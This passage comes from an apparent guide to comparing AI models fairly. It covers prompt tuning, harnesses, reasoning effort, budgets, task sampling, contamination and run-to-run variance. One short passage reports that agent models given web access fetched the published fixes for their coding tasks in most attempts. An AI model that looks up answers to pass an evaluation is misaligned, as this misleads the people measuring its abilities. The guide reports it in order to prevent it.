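The last step matters because choosing the highest-scoring of many prompts also selects for luck. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 20 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60% (invented figures). If the results are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 76%. On new tasks, the chosen prompt would average 60% again. If the tester tuned only one of two equally good models this way and scored it on the same tasks, it would appear to be about 16 points better on average.

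Even Lesort and colleagues didn't equalise everything. They started all the models with the same one-sentence instruction, but ran each tuning method at its own recommended settings, with no common limit on computing. Their results show what people get from these methods at their recommended settings, but are less useful for judging which method or model gains most from a fixed amount of effort.

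Mizrahi and colleagues suggest reporting different summaries for different purposes, which fits the three questions. The average score over prompt wordings shows how a model does for people who don't tune their prompts, so it suits question (a). The score with the best tuned prompt suits question (b), as well as a developer who will choose one prompt for a single product and keep it.

### Harnesses, and tools invented later

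People who compare coding agents often report that the harness has a large effect on scores. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The paper also cites differences of up to 11 points between harnesses for GPT-5.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, noted that almost all such figures come from one run of each combination of model and harness, while repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and reran many of the combinations unchanged. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same set-up did, and no harness was consistently best.

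Some pairings of model and harness did make a real difference, including one with Qwen 3.8 27B. It passed 78.2% of several hundred software repair tasks in Claude Code, 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 70.1% in OpenCode. Each response had a length cap, and OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when it hit the cap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three harnesses. Its lead over Qwen was about 14 points in mini-SWE-agent and 23 in OpenCode, though these gaps are approximate because the Opus scores cover somewhat fewer tasks. Each comparison gives both models the same conditions, but the one in OpenCode makes Qwen look much further behind because the cap mostly affects Qwen.

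*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found an even smaller role for the harness. Across three open-weight models in three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These studies suggest trying each model in two or three well-known harnesses, but they don't justify weeks of searching for the best one. A large gap between harnesses is worth investigating because it may come from a fault that the tester can fix.

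That advice may be less safe for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for GPT-4o on software repairs, which ranged from 23.2% in one harness to 38.8% in another. That range is far wider than any Liu and Han found for Opus 5.5, though some of it may have causes other than the harness, since the scores came from separate sources.

A fair comparison has to settle whether the older model gets tools invented after its release, because the effect could be large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as step-by-step prompting, web browsing and programs that split a job into parts. It measured each technique by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The gain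 is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that reaches a certain score with the technique, and C′ is the compute a model would need to reach that score without it. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate, but it has remained true that a model's score at release is often well below what people later get from the same weights.

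For question (a), the older model shouldn't get the later tools, since its users didn't have them. For question (b), it should get every tool it can use.

Makers now train models to work with tools, but an older model may have had little or no such training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Giving both models the same modern harness could therefore help the newer one a great deal without helping the older one. The tester should try the older model separately with the new tools and with the simpler tools of its time, and keep whichever set works better on the tuning tasks. If the older model's API doesn't support retained reasoning, the tester may also be unable to add it from outside.

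Web access is a special case because it lets an old model use today's web. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A search tool may be harmless for tasks whose answers aren't online, but the tester should check the logs to be sure.

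### Reasoning effort and sampling

Willison's first problem when running Qwen 3.8 27B in LM Studio was the default settings. LM Studio limited the context to 8,192 tokens, and the model's reasoning effort was set to "xhigh", the highest available. Qwen filled the whole context with reasoning even on mundane requests. After he raised the limit to the full 262,144 tokens, the pelican drawing took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning off, the same prompt took 137 seconds, but the bicycle frame came out badly and the pelican's feet missed the pedals.

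A tester who kept both defaults might have recorded repeated failures and concluded that the model couldn't draw. Another tester, using the same 17 GB file but following Willison's advice to start with low or no reasoning, would have found the model fast and usable, though with worse pictures. One drawing at each setting isn't much evidence about quality, but the difference in time is too large to be chance.

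The tester should record how many reasoning tokens the model produced as well as the name of the reasoning setting. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B also ran with reasoning at "default", but it produced an average of 15 tokens per move, which leaves no room for reasoning, and it solved 8.5% of the puzzles. The host's default was evidently different from the one in Willison's copy.

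The effect of effort also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, though it scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all. In the Provider Adapter harness, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester who studied effort in only one of these harnesses would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Effort labels also aren't comparable between makers, and there is no reason to think "high" on GPT-5 produces the same amount of reasoning as "xhigh" on Qwen.

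Sampling settings can also be the same for every model or chosen for each one. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model at home, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 with reasoning on, and 0.7 and 0.80 with it off. Top-p makes the software keep only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches the chosen value. In Raschka's example with five possible tokens, the settings for reasoning leave four candidates. The settings without reasoning leave two if the software applies the temperature first.

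For practical tasks, each maker's recommended temperature is a better starting point than a uniform one, and it is usually also what ordinary users get. The same temperature may affect two models differently, since one may spread its probabilities more widely to begin with, and a setting far from the one its maker intended may make a model worse. Some closed models no longer accept a temperature setting at all. Setting both models to zero doesn't remove all the randomness either. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which is mainly about speed, uses a sensible compromise of 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the maker specifies something else. If a result is close, the tester can try one other setting on each model and see whether the order changes.

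### Matching by cost, time or tokens

Since effort labels don't match, a tester can instead give both models the same budget. This works, but the budget can be in money, time or tokens, and the three can disagree. Two models in the chess study had almost the same success rate:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Output tokens per move | 1,529 | 8,227 |
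| Seconds per move | 21 | 86 |
| Cost per 1,000 moves | $1.92 | $1.68 |

Muse Spark, a closed model from Meta, used more than five times as many tokens and four times as much time, but cost slightly less. A limit of 2,000 tokens per move would have severely handicapped it, while a limit on cost would have slightly favoured it. Token count is a less useful measure than time or cost for most readers, because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and users care about how long they wait rather than how many tokens the model uses.

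The tester should run each model at two or three effort levels and record the success rate, time and cost at each. The time and cost should include failed runs, which are expensive. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. The tester can then compare the models at a chosen budget, such as by the best success rate each reaches for under 10 cents or in under five minutes. Willison's default pelican would exceed a five-minute limit, but the version without reasoning would meet it. For a model running at home, the cost is electricity and a share of the hardware. The tester should also name the machine, because the time depends heavily on it.

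More reasoning effort doesn't always cost more. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run in the Standard harness cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at maximum effort, probably because better planning saved many moves. The harness also affects cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that harnesses with similar success rates could differ by a factor of 40 in tokens per solved task. It recommends choosing a model and harness together, based on their success rate within a limit on tokens or waiting time.

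Falling prices complicate comparisons across time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The estimate uses the cost of running the whole benchmark, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. At those rates, something that cost $1 in August 2025 would cost 10 to 20 cents a year later. Giving each model a $1 budget would therefore let the newer one use several times as much computing. An equal budget is reasonable for question (c), where the buyer has a dollar to spend today. It would be misleading for question (b), because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The paper attributes about a factor of three a year to better algorithms.

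### Tasks that exceed a model's context

A task can be too long for one of the models. This is often the older one, but it can be the open-weight model if the tester's machine doesn't have enough memory for a long context. Testers can handle this in three ways, and the choice can change which model wins.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 tasks are too long for the older model. Each model succeeds in 72 of the 80 shorter tasks, and the newer model also succeeds in 14 of the 20 long ones.

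- If the tester leaves the long tasks out of the older model's average only, it wins by 90% to 86%.
- If the tester leaves them out for both, the models tie at 90%.
- If the long tasks count as failures, the newer model wins by 86% to 72%.

Artificial Analysis uses the first method, averaging whatever workloads it could measure for each service. This may do little harm when measuring speed, but it inflates the success rate of a model that can't attempt the hard cases, because they are left out of its average. Liu and Han count a run that hits a context limit like any other, and most such runs fail. That is the right rule for question (a), unless users of the time had a workaround such as splitting a document into parts. For question (b), the tester should report the shared tasks first and then the long ones separately, with compaction or splitting for the model that needs it. For question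 (c), the tester can use the workaround if the buyer really would, and should include its cost in the total.

### What to fix, tune and report

| | (a) What users got at release | (b) Which weights are more capable | (c) The better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fix: ordinary prompts of each model's time. Report the average over several wordings. | Tune for each model with an equal budget. Report scores on separate test tasks. | Tune if the buyer will. Otherwise fix the buyer's existing prompt for both. |
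| Harness and tools | Fix: what each model's users had. | Tune: try old and current tools on both, and keep each model's best. | Fix: the harness the buyer will run. |
| Reasoning effort | Fix: the setting most users had. Report reasoning tokens. | Tune for each model. Report reasoning tokens. | Tune within the budget. |
| Sampling settings | Fix: the defaults of the service or program. | Start from the maker's recommendation and try one alternative on each model. | Fix: the maker's recommendation, or the host's default if the buyer can't change it. |
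| Cost and time | Report, at the prices of each model's time. | Report, with the same limit on attempts for both. | Fix a budget in money or waiting time. |
| Tasks beyond the context | Count as failures, unless users had a workaround. | Report separately, with compaction or splitting. | Count as failures, or include the cost of the workaround. |

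## Choosing practical tasks without favouring either model

GPT-6 Astra briefly led the leaderboard of RoboDojo, a robotics test with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at the individual tasks. Astra did badly on tasks that required precise movement, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. The specialised models showed the opposite pattern, so one of them might have come first if the test had included a couple more precision tasks.

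An older frontier model and a current open-weight model will have different strengths, so whoever chooses the tasks can decide the result, often without meaning to. To prevent this, the tester should draw the tasks from the kind of work the comparison makes claims about, and finalize the list before seeing any output.

### Sampling from real work

The tester first has to write down what kind of work the claim covers. Willison tried only a handful of tasks, but "competitive with the best" sounds like a claim about many more. A tester might choose "jobs that a programmer could have given to an AI model in an ordinary week of 2025". The result would then apply to programmers' jobs, but not to other work, such as legal research.

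Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. For a comparison of two models, the tester can do this in four steps:

1. Choose a period, such as three months, and list every job in it that fits the description, using emails, tickets and file folders.
2. Write down the reasons for leaving a job out, such as confidential data, and apply them to the whole list. Keep a count of the jobs removed for each reason.
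3. Sort the remaining jobs into kinds and draw some at random from each. If a rare kind gets extra places in the sample, weight its success rate by its share of the original list.
4. Save the input files and the definition of success for each job, with a date, before running either model.

Choosing tasks from a log of old chats usually favours the older model. People learn what a model can do and stop asking for the rest, so a year of GPT-5 chats will contain mostly jobs that GPT-5 did fairly well. The log leaves out jobs that people went back to doing by hand, so an open-weight model that can do those jobs gets no credit for it. Choosing tasks from complaints about GPT-5 has the opposite bias. Choosing them from a list of the work to be done, whether a person or a model did it, avoids both problems.

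The Remote Labor Index, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, samples freelance work in roughly this way. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers supplied the projects. The organisers started with 550 and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system succeeds if human reviewers decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

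The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was launched. The latest scores, in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Not all of this increase comes from better models. The spending limit was originally $30 a project, but it was $50 for the newer models and $150 for Fable 5. The newer models also had newer harnesses and a second agent that criticised drafts. The index provides little evidence about open-weight models so far, because its leaderboard didn't list any in July 2026.

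The organisers excluded physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to appear. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that 15.8% is a share of the remaining projects, not of freelance work in general. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to come with real usefulness. They also note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

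In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) aim to track the frontier, so they picked 11 fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Those fields would be a poor test of Willison's remark, since people are more likely to ask a model on a laptop to file PDFs than to design chips.

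### Choosing tasks after seeing the results

Suppose that two models each succeed in 60% of runs on every task, and that their results are independent (invented figures). A tester runs both models once on 20 tasks. The chance that only the newer model succeeds on a given task is

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24,

so on average it will be the only one to succeed on about five of the 20. The older model will be the only one to succeed on about five others. A post that shows the newer model's five wins would be accurate about every task in it and still give a completely false impression of the two models.

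Testing a new model on tasks that an older one famously failed creates a similar bias. The size of the bias depends on why the older model failed. Suppose both models succeed on 60% of tasks overall. If the older model failed only through bad luck, running it again removes the bias, because it would succeed 60% of the time. But if each model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, and their weak spots are unrelated, the older model would fail every chosen task again while the newer one succeeded on 60% of them. Most real failures are probably a mixture of bad luck and real weakness, so new runs remove only part of the bias. Famous failures are still a good way to find out whether a particular fault has been fixed.

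Removing tasks later can also affect a comparison. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. They dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes sense for a project meant to find what AI still can't do. But in a comparison between Fable 5.1 and a model from the year before, the chart task might have shown one of the largest improvements. Testers should keep a task in the sample even if it becomes easy.

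### What the newer model may have seen

A model's training data ends at its training cut-off, so anything published between the two models' cut-offs can help only the newer one. This could include the task itself, a solution, or a discussion of the older model's mistakes. People are especially likely to publish corrections of a famous failure, and a developer may train its next model on similar examples to fix it. Developers may have done this for Willison's pelican prompt. They can also train a newer model directly on an older model's answers, which is called distillation.

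Some of these advantages are fair. If training on an older model's answers makes a newer model better at programming in general, the improvement is real and will help with new tasks too. Contamination is a problem when the model has learned the answers to the tester's own tasks, because it will do better on them than on similar work. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to past vulnerabilities may have affected the results.

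The easiest precaution is to use unpublished tasks, and most people's own work is already unpublished. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private and publishes 10. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes AA-Briefcase, another private test, of office work with thousands of input files. The open-weight Kimi K3 came second on it to Claude Fable 5.

Even if a task is private, a model may have trained on similar ones. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily raise their scores on a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic its tasks. Such training would also raise scores on a private task of the same type. Keeping tasks private also prevents other people from checking them. Once the tester sends a task to a closed model, the model's maker has a copy. The copy can't help a fixed snapshot, but the tester should check how the maker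 uses such data before giving the same task to its later models.

Tasks made after both training cut-offs give better protection against memorised answers. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, compared eight models on such tasks. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, asked each model to find 15 security bugs in Fider, a small web application for collecting users' feedback. Fider's maintainers had fixed these bugs but published every fix after the models' stated cut-offs. All eight models ran in the same Hacktron harness, which had no internet access, so the models couldn't look up the fixes. Its tools let them only read code and write test scripts.

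The design is more useful than the ranking it produced. Hacktron chose a program on which its harness had already done well against two competitors, and the harness may suit some models better than others. The dates don't remove every advantage either. The faulty code was public before the fixes, so some models may have trained on it, though without the answers. Outsiders also have to trust developers' stated cut-off dates.

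Hacktron's results show that scoring weights matter as well as the choice of tasks. The results fit a rule that gives 5 points for a critical bug, 3 for a high-severity one and 1 for a medium one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 11 of the 15 bugs and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 9, yet both scored 77%, because Gemini found all three critical bugs and Sonnet missed one. With equal weights, Sonnet would have led 73% to 60%. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

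Recent tasks also have a drawback for question (a), which is about what users got from the older model when it was new, because work from late 2026 may differ from what people did in August 2025. The tester can reduce the difference by choosing new examples of old kinds of work, such as invoices that arrived last week.

If a good task is already public, the tester can alter it so that a memorised answer no longer works, for example by changing the numbers, files or requirements. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that uses this idea. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated robot and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It must then do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, so repeating what worked during practice may not be enough.

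If a task may have leaked, it helps to run both models on the original and an altered version. Suppose the newer model's success rate falls from 90% to 70%, while the older model's falls from 60% to 58% (invented figures). The older model's small drop suggests that the altered version is only slightly harder, so memorisation probably accounts for much of the newer model's 20-point drop. This check won't detect a memorised method that still works after the change.

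The newer model also knows about more recent software and events. If a task needs a programming library whose commands changed in early 2026, the older model may fail only because it learned the earlier commands. For question (a), such a task doesn't belong in the sample, since nobody needed those commands in August 2025. For question (b), about the weights, the tester should put the current documentation in both models' prompts. For question (c), about the better choice now, knowledge of current software is a real advantage, and the tester should supply only the documentation that the buyer would.

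The difference in training dates can also hurt the newer model, which may use new commands in a project that still runs on old software. Stating the software version in the prompt helps. But supplying a page of documentation doesn't make the models equally familiar with the software, because one may have trained on thousands of examples. The extra text also puts a model that handles long inputs badly at a disadvantage.

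### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task that both models always pass, or always fail, can't show which is better. These are called ceiling and floor effects, and they weaken a comparison well before the success rates reach 100% or 0%. In this invented example, the newer model always has twice the odds of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Older model | Newer model | Difference |
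|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

The newer model's advantage in odds is the same in every row, but it is much easier to detect in the middle of the table.

Both effects appeared in Artificial Analysis' robot test. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Floor effects are common in tests of long office tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model on AA-Briefcase met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

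On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.67% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83%, or about four projects against two. That difference is far too small to show which was the better model in August 2025. Partial credit can help. The index also compares pairs of AI outputs, which can show that one failed attempt is better than another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) includes a second ranking with partial marks for legal and financial tasks, because few models complete any of them. However, partial credit changes what is being measured, since a half-finished tax return may be useless.

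Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, which explains why these effects are a particular problem when comparing models of different dates. They divide recent history into three eras. From 2022 to 2024, testers used school mathematics and short programming problems. These became too easy for reasoning models, so testers moved on to competition mathematics and expert-level questions. Since 2025, testers have mostly given agents long jobs such as software engineering and web research. In each era, people designed benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and developers then improved their models until the benchmarks no longer separated them. A test from 2024 may be too easy for both GPT-5 and Qwen 3.8 27B, while GDPx is probably too hard for both, since the best model scored 12% at the benchmark's launch in November 2026.

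The date a test was created can also favour one model. Hong and colleagues note that creators often calibrate benchmarks to measure progress beyond what past models could do. If they discard the tasks that the best models of the day can already do, those models score low by design, and later models look better in comparison. Practical tasks taken from a log of work are less exposed to this problem, because their difficulty doesn't depend on what models could do at the time.

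### Epoch's furniture test

Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* describes a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch bought three pieces of IKEA furniture and deliberately made some mistakes while building them. It often kept building after a mistake, so the fault wasn't always in the last visible step. The test consists of 60 photos of the partly built furniture, some of which show correct work. For each photo, the model gets the official manual, a zoom tool and a way to run Python code, and has to identify any mistake and the step where it was made. The best score rose from 28% (Claude Opus 4.5) in November 2025 to 80% (GPT-6 Astra) in September 2026.

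Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;* reports that Epoch originally planned to have models give people assembly instructions, but the results were often chaotic. Checking photos for known mistakes is much easier to score, but it is a narrower skill, so the 80% doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a whole build. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports Epoch's warning that 60 photos of three builds make it hard to know how far the results apply to other physical tasks. Photos of the same build share a manual and parts, so a model that misreads one diagram may get several photos wrong.

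The choice of a visual task also affects how far behind open-weight models appear. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* reports that the best open-weight model in this test, Kimi K3, was about seven months behind the frontier, compared with about 4.4 months on general capability. Two other popular open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, couldn't be tested because they don't accept images.

Even the share of photos that contain a mistake could change which model wins. Epoch found that Gemini and Qwen models tended to report mistakes that weren't there, while earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to miss real ones. In an invented example, one model reports a mistake in every photo and correctly identifies 60% of the real ones. Another identifies only 30% of the real mistakes but accepts 95% of the correct builds. If 90% of the photos contain a mistake, the first model wins by 54% to 36.5%. If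 half of them do, it loses by 30% to 62.5%. The right share depends on how often people who ask for help have made a mistake, which is another reason to sample from real requests.

### Using a pilot to find useful tasks

It is hard to guess which tasks will be difficult for a model, so a small pilot is more reliable. IKEA's complexity ratings had no clear relationship to the models' scores. The camera angle, the subtlety of the mistake and how much was built after it mattered more.

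The tester should preferably run the pilot on models that aren't in the comparison, such as another closed model and another open-weight model. If nearly all pilot runs pass a task, or nearly all fail it, the tester can leave that task out of the main test.

If only the two competing models are available, the tester can run each twice on every task and keep the tasks with one, two or three successes out of four. This rule doesn't favour either model, because swapping their results would leave the same tasks in the sample. Keeping only the tasks that the older model failed would favour the newer one. The tester should apply the rule separately to each kind of work and keep each kind's original weight in the total, so that an easy kind doesn't disappear from it. The main test needs new runs, because luck in the pilot runs affected which tasks were kept.

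The selected tasks will exaggerate the difference between the models in everyday use. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both models succeed on 70 and both fail on 10. On the other 20, the newer model succeeds on 12 and the older one on 8. The newer model leads by 60% to 40% on those 20 selected tasks, but only by 82% to 78% on all 100. The tester should also run a few of the tasks that the pilot removed, and report an estimate for the full list. Someone who wants to know whether a model is "competitive" in Willison's sense needs that estimate.

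## How much results vary between runs, and how many runs are needed

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same office job three times. Claude had to deal with a staff grievance and its follow-up work in several business programs, and its score was the weighted share of checks that the finished work passed. It scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679, even though every program started in the same state each time.

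They picked this case to illustrate the problem, so the spread is probably wider than usual. Smaller swings can still reverse a comparison. On another job, an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in its three runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so a tester who ran each model once could have found either one far ahead.

### Where the variation comes from

Results vary between runs partly because of sampling, and in a long task an early difference can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token.

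Long jobs also have more places to go wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that if a job has 12 checks and each passes 95% of the time independently, all 12 pass only 54% of the time, which makes the outcome of the whole job about as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Results still vary at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Differences inside a real model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

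In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same request can get different answers mainly because the load on a shared server keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025). The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the calculation. Many engineers had thought that parallel processor cores finished at unpredictable times and so changed the order of calculations. The company released code intended to fix the problem, but someone using a closed model can't install it on the maker's servers.

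A model that handles one request at a time on a laptop avoids this problem, so its outputs at temperature zero should vary less between runs. This doesn't make it more reliable, because it may repeat the same failure.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example of how a small numerical difference can decide whether a model completes a task. They ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on a request to add a feature to Django, a free web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second looked through a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

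### How large the variation is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, combining three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures. They ran each set-up ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. For example, DeepSWE-preview scored 28.8% in one run and 32.4% in another with nothing changed.

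Most private tests have far fewer than 500 tasks, so their scores vary more. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes

1.5 × √(500/20) = 7.5 points

on 20 similar tasks. Two runs of one model on such a test would quite often differ by ten points.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the set-ups, and sometimes increased it. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, which would understate the model's performance in ordinary use. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures in that harness.

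*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on shorter reasoning tasks, running each set-up 30 times. Results varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. On questions that required facts from several articles, the best prompting method beat the next-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a tester who ran each method once would have had nearly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win.

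In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) measured variation between runs of a system that uses Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B to rank possible diagnoses of rare diseases. Later stages comment on the ranking without changing it. Chen removed these stages one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, although none of the removed stages could have affected it. Without these reruns, someone could easily have mistaken such a change for evidence that a stage was making the system less accurate.

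The unit of the score can make the variation between runs look larger or smaller. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rated models like human contestants, using eight programming contests. In three runs of the same contests, the open-weight MiniMax-M2 had average ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483. The highest and lowest are 349 points apart, a gap at which the higher-rated of two contestants should finish ahead about 88% of the time. Kimi K2, also open-weight, stayed between 1919 and 1948. In a hard contest, solving one more problem can move the rating by more than a thousand points, so a small change in the number of problems solved can look like a large change in ability.

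### Whether weaker models need more runs

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the records of 90 software failures and asked which component had caused each one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, were run three times on every case. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, Luna was right in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases across its three runs. Sol's scores in Codex were within about a percentage point of each other, and in another harness they differed by at most 4.5 points.

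The difference is clearer in individual cases. Luna's outcome changed between runs, from solved to unsolved or the reverse, in 32% to 36% of the cases, depending on the harness. Sol's changed in 7% to 8%.

These shares give an estimate of how much a single run varies. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the variance of one run is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The chance of a mixed result in three runs is

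1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

so the average variance is a third of the share of tasks with mixed results. It comes to about 0.115 for Luna and 0.025 for Sol. To measure both models' success rates on these cases equally precisely, a tester would need four or five times as many runs of Luna.

Part of the reason is that Sol's success rate is closer to 100%, which leaves less room for variation. But if every case were equally hard for Sol, its 87% success rate in Codex would imply a variance of 0.11, so Sol is also much more consistent in which cases it solves.

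Luna's range of 14 points is wide even given its mixed results. If the cases varied independently, three runs would typically span about 6 points. The wider range may be luck, or something such as a temporary fault at the host may have affected many cases in one run. Spreading the runs over several days helps with this too.

Other measurements partly agree. Potatmitis and colleagues tested 12 models, and the two with the lowest average scores varied most between runs. However, the steadiest set-up in the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which was far from the strongest of the three models. A model that fails almost every task is as predictable as one that passes almost every task. Bi and colleagues tested only models from 2026, so their results are evidence about weaker models rather than older ones. An older frontier model may need more runs than a current open-weight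 model, but the tester should check this with a pilot.

For a fixed total number of runs, the comparison is most precise when each model's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Luna would then get about twice as many runs as Sol. But with six runs per case, giving Luna four and Sol two instead of three each would narrow the margin of error on these cases by only about 6%. A model's upcoming retirement is a better reason to give it extra runs.

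### The standard error of a comparison

The calculations below use the statistical framework from Evan Miller's *Adding error bars to evals* (2024), which researchers often cite for its advice on error bars and paired tests. A paired test gives both models the same tasks and compares their results task by task.

Suppose that a tester runs models A and B on n tasks, k times each.

1. On each task, A and B have true success rates, and the difference between them varies from task to task. V is the variance of that true difference across the kind of task the comparison is about.

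2. The tester doesn't see the true difference, only an estimate of it from k runs of each model. Luck in the runs adds a variance of (wA + wB)/k, where wA and wB are the average values of p(1 − p) for the two models. If a judge scores each run, any inconsistency in the judging adds to these terms.

3. The variance of the observed difference on one task is therefore V + (wA + wB)/k.

4. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

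√( [V + (wA + wB)/k] / n )

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, which is the variation between repeated runs. It points out that rerunning the same tasks can't reduce data noise.

In an invented example, V is 0.09, which means the true differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. Both wA and wB are 0.15, towards the high end of what the studies above imply. With 40 tasks and one run of each model, the standard error is

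√( (0.09 + 0.30) / 40 ) ≈ 0.099,

and the interval is about ±19 points. The table gives the margins for other combinations, in percentage points.

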